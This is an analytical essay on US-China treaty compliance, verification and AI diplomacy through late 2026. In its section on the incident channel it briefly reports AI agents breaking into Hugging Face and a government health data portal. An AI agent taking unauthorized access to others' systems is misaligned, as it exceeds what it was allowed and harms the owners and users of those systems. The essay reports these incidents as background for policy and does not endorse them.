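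Article VIII also differs from arms control in two ways. Countries cannot formally rescind their acceptance of it, so they have no lawful exit, and the IMF checked a country's conduct before encouraging it to sign. Nobody checked the Soviet Union before it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and it went on to run a vast secret weapons program. An AI agreement could copy the IMF's practice by requiring each country to declare its data centers and admit inspectors before it receives any benefits.

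Selection affects how much credit each country deserves for its record. China's compliance with a treaty that barely constrains it is weak evidence that it would comply with one that limited a major military program, and the same is true of the United States and Russia. Von Stein's results suggest that a legal commitment does little to restrain a state once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. The ABM and INF treaties fit this pattern. The United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted missile defenses, and Russia had turned against the INF Treaty before the dispute over its missile.

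### How other countries react to an exit

Schmidt's study follows what other countries do after a withdrawal. It covers multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations from 1945 through 2010. In the conference draft, Schmidt counts 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties but only 572 cases in which a state left while others remained bound. Because one departure can encourage others, the analysis uses only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave.

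Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many treaties each country joined every year that the departing state already belonged to. The calculation compares members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general decline in new treaties. Schmidt matched the countries on trade, democracy, national power and their earlier cooperation with the departing state.

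In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with that state, relative to non-members. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications than the 368 expected. Non-members showed no similar decline. Cooperation also did not fall in the two years before the exit, which counts against the idea that the withdrawal merely reflected relations that had already broken down.

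Withdrawals are public, so if they gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, non-members should have become more cautious too. Schmidt concludes that the countries left behind react to a damaged relationship and to their own losses. The effect was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had many members.

This finding weakens one of Beijing's arguments. Except for the Iran nuclear deal, China was outside the arms control agreements that Washington left, so it resembles the non-members in Schmidt's data, whose cooperation did not fall. But China had more at stake in American missile defenses than most outsiders have in other countries' treaties, so the average for non-members may understate its reaction.

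Schmidt left out two-party treaties, where it is often unclear which side ended the agreement, so the data do not include the ABM Treaty or New START. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The UN's records also omit states that stop complying without formally withdrawing, so Schmidt cannot say whether a breach does more damage than an exit. Schmidt also did not test whether the departing states kept their other promises.

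In a later article, Schmidt finds that when a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members reform it faster, but negotiations on other subjects suffer. The faster reform does not help much when the treaty is between only two countries.

### Whether leaders look at the past

Schmidt's results show how countries respond to an exit, but not what their leaders think about the departing state's next promise. The largest debate about how leaders use past conduct concerns resolve, meaning a state's willingness to risk war. Resolve differs from reliability, since a government can be quick to fight and still keep its treaties.

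Daryl Press studied decisions in Europe in the 1930s and during the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi or American leaders predicted an opponent's behavior from whether it had backed down before. They looked at its current power and interests. Jonathan Mercer argued that leaders usually blame circumstances when an adversary backs down, so it does not acquire a reputation for weakness. He argued that leaders are more likely to attribute an adversary's behavior to its character when it stands firm.

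Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo objected that Press looked for evidence in the wrong period. By the time a crisis begins, they argued, leaders have already used the opponent's past conduct to judge its interests, so they may have no reason to mention it. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister took Britain's past behavior in colonial disputes as a sign that it would not fight. A historian who read only the records of the crisis itself would miss this.

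One study tested whether states that back down attract more challenges, using data on 2,332 military disputes from 1816 to 2001. A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in the past decade. The comparison allowed for power, geography, alliances and how often each country got into disputes. States do not yield at random, so part of the effect may still come from a weakness that the data do not capture.

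An article in War on the Rocks cites research on a trait close to reliability, which found that countries that honor their alliances attract more partners and get better terms than countries that break their word. A skeptic in the same debate, also writing for War on the Rocks, conceded that the American record probably influences how potential adversaries see the United States, but denied that Washington must intervene in one country to coerce another.

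The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Past conduct seems to affect expectations largely by shaping beliefs about what a government wants. For example, a Chinese official might conclude from the ABM withdrawal that Washington values missile defense highly. That inference would be fairly sound, but it would help him predict American conduct under another limit on missile defenses more than under a limit on AI.

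### What survey experiments add

Experiments remove the selection problem because researchers decide at random who hears about a violation. However, these experiments measure the opinions of ordinary people, who do not negotiate treaties.

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) describes a survey of 1,098 Americans in late 2016. They read about an imaginary treaty in which South Korea had promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some then read that it had kept the promise, and others that it had tortured captured North Korean agents. All rated how likely South Korea was to keep a new agreement on protecting historical artifacts in wartime. Reading about the violation lowered that rating by 23.3 percentage points.

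This is good evidence that a single violation can change expectations, at least when people know little else. But South Korea is an American ally, and respondents might judge a rival more harshly. They also heard about the violation minutes before answering, with no competing news.

Other experiments have tested reactions to withdrawal. *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* told respondents about the American plan to leave the Open Skies Treaty. Some also read the Defense Department's claim that Russia continually violated the treaty, some read a congressional chairman's claim that it provided stability, and others read both or neither. Respondents' opinions largely followed party lines.

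Arias's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* draws on experiments in the United States in January 2025 and in Argentina. She found that an announcement of withdrawal is mainly a cue to the leader's own supporters. It can weaken Republican support for particular forms of cooperation, but public support for international institutions elsewhere stays largely intact, and she considers a cascade of withdrawals unlikely. Governments may behave differently from their publics. Schmidt cites earlier research in which one state's departure from an organization made others more likely to leave.

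None of these experiments compares a lawful withdrawal with a secret violation of the same treaty. The South Korean survey could be adapted to do this by telling one group that Seoul had given notice and left the treaty, and another that inspectors had caught it cheating. Until someone runs such a test on officials as well as the public, the claim that a withdrawal harms trust less than a secret violation rests mostly on the reasoning about notice and honesty.

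### From one subject to another

Critics who use China's arms control record to predict its conduct on AI assume that a reputation carries over between subjects. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that states have several reputations, which differ by subject, so a country could be trustworthy on trade but not on weapons.

The South Korean survey supports a moderate version of this view. Americans who had read about the violation had the lowest expectations for another treaty on prisoners. Their expectations were 4.7 points higher for the artifacts treaty and another 10 points higher for a treaty on tariffs. If Americans would otherwise trust South Korea equally on artifacts and tariffs, more than half of the 23-point loss would still apply to tariffs. The survey did not test that assumption, and people may think tariff promises are easier to keep.

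The South Koreans expected more damage than the Americans reported. They thought Americans would distrust their country about as much on tariffs as on artifacts. Governments may similarly overestimate how widely a broken promise will hurt them.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down over territory in the previous year was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so for a decade. Backing down over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

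Schmidt found some evidence to the contrary. After a state left an economic or security treaty, the remaining members also joined fewer environmental and human rights treaties with it. Exits from environmental and human rights treaties had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation. The spillover shrank when Schmidt excluded treaties that covered both kinds of subject. The sample also contains far more economic exits than security ones.

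A plausible way to reconcile these findings is that countries hurt by an exit become less willing to deal with the departing state in general, while onlookers draw narrower conclusions. If so, China's arms control record is relevant to an AI agreement but should carry less weight than it would for another arms control treaty. It should carry more weight for an agreement on military AI, which would raise similar problems of secrecy and inspection, than for one on the safety of commercial models.

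### After a change of leader

Research mostly suggests that foreign governments do not blame US treaty exits on particular presidents. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no statistical difference between countries still led by the person who had backed down and those with a new leader. In Schmidt's data, the effect of an exit also varied little with whether the departing state had changed leaders.

France is a partial exception. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew from the agreement governing NATO forces on French territory. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still sought to punish France in negotiations. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until about 1970, the year de Gaulle died. The number returned to its earlier level by 1972, a recovery Schmidt considers unusual.

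These findings concern how other countries react, and those reactions may be poor predictions of later conduct. Julia Gray and Jeffrey Kucik, whom Schmidt cites, found that how well a state complies with its treaties changes when new leaders bring new preferences. American policy changed in this way when Biden extended New START after Trump had declined to.

A secret breach can outlast the leader who began it. The Soviet germ weapons program continued under four leaders, including Mikhail Gorbachev, even while he was signing arms control treaties with Washington. A secret program has its own staff, budget and protectors, and a new leader may find it easier to leave it alone than to admit that it exists. A lawful exit requires the leader to make a public decision, so it is better evidence about that leader than an inherited breach is.

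China's record also spans several leaders. It joined the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons between 1984 and 1997, long before Xi Jinping took power in 2012. The rapid growth of its arsenal, the alleged test of 2020 and its accession to the Arms Trade Treaty all came under Xi. The record under Xi should be a better guide to how he would carry out a new agreement than the treaties his predecessors joined.

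## Choosing a fair comparison

A government can only break promises it has made, so a clean record means more when the government had many chances to break them. China's treaties have put almost no limits on its nuclear forces, while the United States and Russia spent decades under such limits. A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters and how much the result depends on what counts as a failure. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real government's honesty.

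### Three imaginary states

Suppose each state has a fixed but unknown chance of keeping any binding limit. Before looking at its record, treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, a starting point that statisticians call Beta(1,1). Bayesian updating means revising that belief as evidence arrives. The estimated chance that the state will keep its next agreement is then:

(agreements kept + 1) / (agreements + 2)

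In effect, every state starts with one kept promise and one broken promise, so a short record cannot produce a score of 0 or 1.

States A and B have each accepted four binding limits. State A has secretly breached none of them, and State B has secretly breached two. State C has never accepted a binding limit. The standard deviation in the table measures how widely the plausible values spread around each estimate.

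| State | Agreements kept | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 5/6, or 0.83 | 0.14 |
| A, if two lawful exits count as failures | 2 of 4 | 3/6, or 0.50 | 0.19 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 3/6, or 0.50 | 0.19 |
| C | None to keep | 1/2, or 0.50 | 0.29 |

B and C have the same estimate, but B has a mixed record, while nobody knows anything about C. The outcome of one new agreement would therefore change C's estimate more. If both states kept their next agreement, C's estimate would rise to 0.67 and B's only to 0.57. If both broke it, C's would fall to 0.33 and B's to 0.43.

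State A's score depends on whether its withdrawals from agreements count as failures. They do if the question is whether an agreement will last ten years, but not if the question is whether A is cheating today. A critic and a defender of A can therefore apply the same formula to the same record and still disagree.

### Breaches that nobody catches

The calculation so far assumes that outsiders discover every breach. To drop that assumption, we can suppose that every state is either honest and never breaches an agreement, or a cheat that breaches each agreement with a probability of 0.5. We start with even odds that a given state is honest.

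If inspectors catch every breach, a cheating state that breaks each agreement with a probability of 0.5 has a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) of a clean record across four agreements. A clean record then raises the probability that a state is honest from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 1/16), or 0.94. If inspectors catch only half of the breaches, the cheating state looks clean on each agreement with a probability of 0.75 and on all four with a probability of 0.32, so the same record raises the probability of honesty only to 0.76.

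| Share of breaches caught | Clean under four agreements | Clean under two | Never bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| One in ten | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

When detection is poor, a state that has kept every promise looks almost the same as one that has never made any. The model's result for State B is also harsh, because one proven breach is enough to show that a state is not honest. The model leaves out the possibility of false accusations, which would make a charge less conclusive.

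### Where the three countries fit

The United States resembles State A if one counts the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, START I and New START. No one has established that it secretly breached any of the four, and it lawfully left two. Russia resembles State B, and its two breaches were the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile. Its score falls from 3/6 to 2/6 if its suspension of New START counts as a third breach. The score falls to 3/8 if one instead adds the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which Moscow very probably breached.

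China resembles State C because its nuclear forces have faced almost no binding limits. Its record looks better if one includes the same two conventions, since no public evidence establishes that it breached either. Keeping two agreements out of two would give it 3/4. But violations of both conventions are hard to detect, so the lower rows of the second table are a better guide, and there China's odds are only a little better than even.

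Another way to fill the gap in China's record is to use other states' records. The estimate then depends on which states are chosen, even though China's own conduct is the same in every case. Pooling A and B gives six kept agreements out of eight, and so an estimate of 7/10 for China. An analyst who thinks Russia is the closest match, as another authoritarian rival of the United States, would use B alone and get 3/6. If two mid-sized nuclear powers had each kept two limits, using their records alone would give 5/6.

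### An absolute standard

Critics of arms control often ask whether a government has kept all its promises. Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) argues in its foreword that Americans have hurt themselves for a century by expecting other parties to "righteously adhere" to agreements. On this view, other governments' cheating does not excuse China's, and an imperfect record is a reason not to sign.

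Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed historical cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* and found that few agreements have had no violations. Even the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which they consider among the most successful, have had violators. They argue that a partly successful agreement can still make war less likely or less cruel.

An absolute standard makes sense when nobody can check compliance and one breach would be disastrous. In that case, it is a reason to refuse any country's unverified promises. China's failure to meet it would not show that China is less reliable than the United States or Russia, because no major power would meet it.

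### The two largest arsenals and the mid-sized powers

Comparing China with the United States and Russia is a fair way to test a charge of hypocrisy. It also gives the best evidence of how powerful states behave once treaties restrict weapons they want. But it cannot be used to rate China's record, because China was not bound by those treaties.

Britain and France are the better comparison for China's secrecy and refusal to negotiate, because they too are smaller nuclear powers. But they are American allies, so they are a poor guide to whether China would comply with an arms limit.

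### China's own earlier conduct

Judging China by its own past behavior avoids relying on another country's record, but most of that behavior concerns promises that were easy to keep or hard to check. Its nuclear exports are more informative. In the 1980s, according to Gallagher, Chinese companies exported nuclear power plants to Pakistan and small research reactors to Iran, among other deals that established suppliers had turned down. The government then lacked both the knowledge and the legal authority to control exports of goods with both civilian and nuclear uses.

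As China came to depend on foreign trade, it grew more cautious and avoided deals when it expected to lose more from American sanctions than it would gain from the sale. Its early exports did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had not yet joined. Its conduct changed as it stood to lose more from sanctions, several years before it accepted the treaty's legal obligations.

Critics also cite China's trade promises. By the US Trade Representative's count, China promised at least eight times between 2010 and 2016 not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for access to its market (Morrison, 2019, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*). In 2018 the office found that Chinese officials were still applying pressure through ownership rules and licensing. The United States was a party to this dispute and had never taken the issue to the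 World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system. Still, China probably wouldn't have had to keep repeating the promise if it had worked. Much of the pressure came through unwritten practices, which companies were afraid to report.

### The cyber pledge of September 2015

People arguing about whether to trust China more often cite two promises that Xi Jinping made in Washington on September 25, 2015. One was that neither China nor the United States would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a commercial advantage. The two governments negotiated the wording and each issued the same text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015). The pledge did not cover spying for national security, and China appeared to accept the distinction between such spying and commercial theft for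 the first time.

The pledge followed unusual American pressure. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on hackers, and shortly before Xi's visit newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to impose them. China sent a high-level delegation for four days of talks.

The main evidence on what happened next comes from FireEye, an American security company. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers the activity of 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. According to the Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, FireEye counted more than 60 active operations in 2013, just over 30 by early 2015, about two dozen before the agreement and a handful afterward.

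More than half of the fall therefore came before the pledge. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014 and suspected that military reforms under Xi, public exposure of the hackers and American punishment had all contributed. Beijing may already have decided to cut back, and begun to do so, before it made the pledge. Research on IMF commitments faced the same selection problem, because governments had often changed their behavior before they signed.

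The hacking did not stop either. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. The victims in 2016 included at least two American firms, but FireEye had no evidence that the hackers had taken data from them, according to Fortune (2016). A senior Obama administration official was not yet ready to say that China was fully complying.

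FireEye could see only part of the hacking, mainly through its own customers and investigations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* adds that Chinese hackers may have become stealthier, in which case the drop in detected attacks would be larger than the real drop. This is the detection problem in the calculation above. But the US assistant attorney general for national security confirmed FireEye's findings, so the decline was probably real.

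American officials and experts later disagreed about whether China was keeping the pledge. In March 2018 the Trade Representative concluded that China was still conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks. CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement* reports that this meant China had violated the deal, but that the finding included no specifics about the incidents. The cyber policy expert James Lewis told Inside Cybersecurity that "most people think" the deal was holding. According to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said "We think they are" when asked whether China was violating it, but added that attacks had dropped dramatically.

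Other figures that critics use are inconclusive. Morrison cites a Justice Department official who said that China was involved in more than 90 percent of the department's economic espionage cases from 2011 to 2018, but that period starts four years before the pledge. Morrison also notes that Washington has published no official statistics on such hacking. Even a confirmed Chinese attack on a company breaches the pledge only if the aim was commercial, which is hard to prove from outside.

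Commercial hacking probably fell sharply for several years but did not end, and China probably violated the pledge at least sometimes. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* reports that many observers saw the decline as a temporary change of tactics, partly because China never admitted its earlier theft. They may be right about the motive, but the useful point for someone designing an agreement is that Beijing changed its behavior under a credible threat of sanctions and while private companies were watching closely. Lawfare credits those companies with supplying the evidence of compliance that the agreement did not provide for.

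### The South China Sea statement

At the same press conference, Xi said of Chinese construction in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea, that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The remark surprised many American officials, and the Congressional Research Service wrote two weeks later that its meaning was unclear. Obama had raised the subject, but the two governments issued no agreed text on it.

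Less than a year later, The New York Times' *New Photos Cast Doubt on China's Vow Not to Militarize Disputed Islands* reported evidence against the promise. The Pentagon has since said China put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on its Spratly outposts in 2018. Missiles on an island are military in any ordinary sense, though Chinese officials call such installations defensive.

This is a fair example of China contradicting a public assurance from Xi. It is weaker evidence of how China complies with treaties, because Xi described an intention without defining "militarization", and his statement set no deadline and provided for no inspections or penalty. Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control works best when everyone understands exactly what it forbids.

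Xi made both promises to the same president on the same day, so his character cannot explain why he kept one better than the other. The cyber pledge had negotiated wording and a threat of sanctions behind it, and outsiders could partly check whether China complied. The islands statement had neither negotiated wording nor a sanctions threat, though outsiders could check it with commercial satellite photographs. Xi also had much more at stake in the islands, which China claims as its territory, so these two cases cannot show how much of the difference came from the terms of the promises.

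### Agreements with similar verification

Comparing agreements is more useful for prediction than comparing countries. A proposed treaty with inspections is best compared with other treaties that have them, and one that relies on promises alone with others that do the same. Russia complied much better with START I, which had inspections, than with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none, so a single score for Russia would be too low for treaties with inspections and too high for those without.

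China offers few cases of the first kind. It accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but these do not count or limit weapons it wants to keep. In the test ban negotiations, it accepted verification but objected to some of the terms. According to Gallagher, China agreed that the treaty needed on-site inspections but wanted stricter rules for starting them, because it feared that powerful countries would use them to spy. It also wanted the monitoring network to include satellites, so that countries without their own would depend less on those that had them.

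### How much an inspector may see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this fear of spying is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but it may also reveal where a country's forces are weak or how to attack them. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can catch cheating without making those forces more vulnerable.

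In their model, one state can arm secretly and another tries to detect it. The first state has no reason to cheat when:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. *G* is what the state gains if it arms successfully instead of being caught and punished, λ is the chance of success in one period, *k* is the cost of trying, and δ discounts the future. On the left side, *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. A state that cheats loses that reward if it succeeds in arming, because everyone then sees it, or if it fails but monitors detect the attempt, which they do with probability τ.

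With illustrative values of 30 for *G*, 4 for *S*, 1 for *k* and 0.1 for λ, and with almost no discounting, monitors must have at least a 44 percent chance of detecting cheating. If the inspected state could safely allow inspections with up to a 60 percent chance of detection, any level between 44 and 60 percent would work. If it could safely allow only 30 percent, no agreement would be possible, even if both governments wanted one. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

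Three of their historical cases illustrate the argument:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft. That would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.
- In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that both hid weapons programs and guarded his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.
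- In the INF talks, Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that it could not accept them at its own plants. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections, with a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

The Iraqi case shows the risk of reading too much into Chinese secrecy. A government may refuse inspectors because it is cheating, but it may also be complying and fear what else they will see.

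Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worse in closed societies, where inspectors would learn more that was not already public, and for technologies with civilian uses, where inspectors must look more closely to tell compliance from cheating. Both conditions would apply to an AI agreement with China. They suggest that better remote sensing could help, as satellites did in the Cold War, and so could a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. But both sides would have to trust that inspector, and Iraq's experience shows why they might not.

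The claim that sufficient monitoring leaves "no need for trust" goes further than the evidence. The model behind it assumes that a state responds as soon as it detects the other cheating. But the United States confronted Russia about the 9M729 missile in 2013 and left the INF Treaty six years later, by which time Russia had deployed the missile. The model also works less well when false alarms are frequent, because a state that complies might still be punished. The faint seismic signal from Lop Nur would create this problem for a test ban.

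Character still matters in this account, since governments differ in how much they want a forbidden weapon and how much they fear being caught. Negotiators can do little about Beijing's character, but they can negotiate terms such as which sites inspectors visit, what their instruments record and what happens after a violation. An American who doubts China's word and a Chinese official who expects the United States to spy or withdraw would both have reason to focus on those terms.

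## AI talks and promises between the United States and China

The United States and China have dealt with each other directly on AI since 2024. That record is short, but it is more relevant to an AI agreement than anything they did about missiles. By December 2026 they had held two confirmed rounds of official talks, agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and reached an oral understanding about military decisions. None of these included measurable limits, inspections or penalties.

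### The talks and the nuclear promise of 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to McGuire, the United States sent leading technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, also says the Chinese delegates were Foreign Ministry officials without technical training.

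Both accounts of the meeting come from Americans. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had also raised China's misuse of AI. McGuire takes the Chinese complaint as proof that Beijing saw the talks as a way to get technology. But if Li Bin is right that Chinese officials see falling behind as a danger in itself, their diplomats may have believed they were discussing security. Either way, the meeting produced no measure against the risks the Americans had described.

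In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this a sensible and important step but a poor model for harder agreements, because it did not restrict how either country develops AI. He expects nuclear weapons to be "a class of one", the only military field in which the two governments would give up the advantages of AI.

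### The dialogue and the incident channel

AI came up again in September 2026 during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation arrangement. Economic officials led both sides, with Vice Premier He Lifeng representing China and Treasury Secretary Bessent the United States, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Americans had complained in 2024 that China sent the wrong people, and R Street had already objected to putting the Treasury in charge, arguing that a finance ministry should not set technical norms for AI safety.

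After Xi's state visit that month, the governments published nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits", to meet again in November and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Only the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

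China's conduct in September was somewhat more encouraging than in Geneva. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the US trade representative said chip controls were not on the agenda. It adds that Beijing joined the talks even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies on September 8 of "distilling" American models, or training new models on their outputs. In July 2024, by contrast, China had halted nuclear consultations because of arms sales to Taiwan. But Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than an accusation against six companies, and the AI talks took place alongside trade talks that China wanted.

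Huxiu also retells a CNN report about a near miss in the spring of 2026. An AI system used by American military analysts produced a false report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. The Pentagon would not comment, and neither government has said that the episode led to the incident channel. If the account is accurate, it shows why a channel might be useful and how a human check can fail, since people had already approved the operation based on the report.

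The AI incident channel requires steps that neither country has announced. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to computer systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

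Recent incidents of this kind have involved American systems. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. For a channel to work, Washington would therefore have to admit embarrassing failures by American companies as well as hear about Chinese ones. According to Huxiu, the governments had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. If each decides alone, a government could choose not to report an incident without breaking its promise.

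In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). United Daily News gave November 27 as the date of the next dialogue. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what came of it, so the known results by December are the agreement to talk and the plan for a channel.

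### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day they and Putin issued their declaration on nuclear war. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

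The Chinese account is compatible with the American one but vaguer, and only the American account is about military operations. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase that Rediff (2026) quotes beside Bessent's claim. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary mentions no specific limits on military systems.

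Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last would let a commander approve an offensive and leave each strike to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

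If both governments mean it, the understanding goes beyond the nuclear promise of 2024 and counts against McGuire's prediction that nuclear weapons would remain the only case of their kind. But it is weak evidence, because the understanding in its narrowest form would prevent very little that either military wants to do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. The United States has similar plans. On September 30 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Such a command could still keep humans involved, but both militaries have a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

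### How opponents of a binding deal use history

McGuire argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe, and that China's leaders have had no similar experience. He leaves American treaty withdrawals out of this comparison, although he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during the first Trump administration, which withdrew from the INF and Open Skies treaties.

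His main argument rests on China's incentives rather than its record, which implies that China's past conduct need not decide its future conduct. He writes that Beijing will not accept or keep real limits as long as it believes it can catch up in AI and does not fear punishment for cheating. China was about eight months behind when he wrote. He wants Washington to tighten chip controls until the gap is 18 to 24 months, because China would then have reason to want limits on American AI and would be "far more likely" to comply.

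The plan has two problems. McGuire says any agreement made now would be impossible to verify, but expects superior American AI to make Beijing fear detection later. He does not explain how better models would reveal a secret training run. The plan also requires the United States to accept limits on its own AI just when its lead is largest. The end of the ABM Treaty suggests that a president with a technological advantage may prefer to use it.

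R Street warns against signing anything binding, citing Japan's exit from the naval treaty system and the Soviet germ weapons program. Japan left in 1934 and built warships freely, while its former partners had planned their fleets around the limits. But Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Naval Treaty required, so its partners had time to respond. R Street's argument about Japan would apply to any country that lawfully leaves a treaty. R Street doesn't discuss China's arms control record or American exits, although the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is a more recent example of a country leaving a treaty its partners had planned around.

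The harshest prediction comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research group. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They draw comparisons with Germany under the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet Union and China's own trade agreements, but cite no Chinese breach of an arms control treaty. The trade record is relevant to how Beijing treats foreign companies, but the inference from Germany and the Soviet Union depends on treating all authoritarian rivals as comparable.

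Dodge and Hochberg consider American conduct in one respect, saying that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" while agreements were in effect. Courts, Congress and the press make it harder to keep a program secret, but the claim is too strong, since the United States missed its legal deadline for destroying chemical weapons. The claim also covers only the period before the United States withdraws from an agreement.

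Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI cannot be inspected, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, and because computing time, trained models and engineers are not kept in one place where inspectors can count them. They disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument. They nevertheless want strict controls on chips, including those already sold and those that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. To enforce such controls, Washington would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. An inspector would need much of the same information, so if either task is feasible to some degree, the other is too.

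### The case for talking

Writers who favor cooperation mostly avoid predicting whether China would keep a treaty, because they propose something smaller. Chan and Triolo discuss what would make an incident channel work but do not compare the two countries' treaty records. In the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the exchange of testing methods Bessent described.

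The arms control record matters less for these proposals, because a government can share a testing method or report an accident without giving up a capability. Even the skeptics accept some of these measures. R Street favors crisis channels and voluntary norms, and McGuire said at a panel that the dialogue could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA. He also thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. The main disagreement is therefore over binding limits, which neither government has yet proposed to the other.

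### Washington under the same test

McGuire asks whether China would accept a limit on AI and keep to it. It is also doubtful that the United States would do so.

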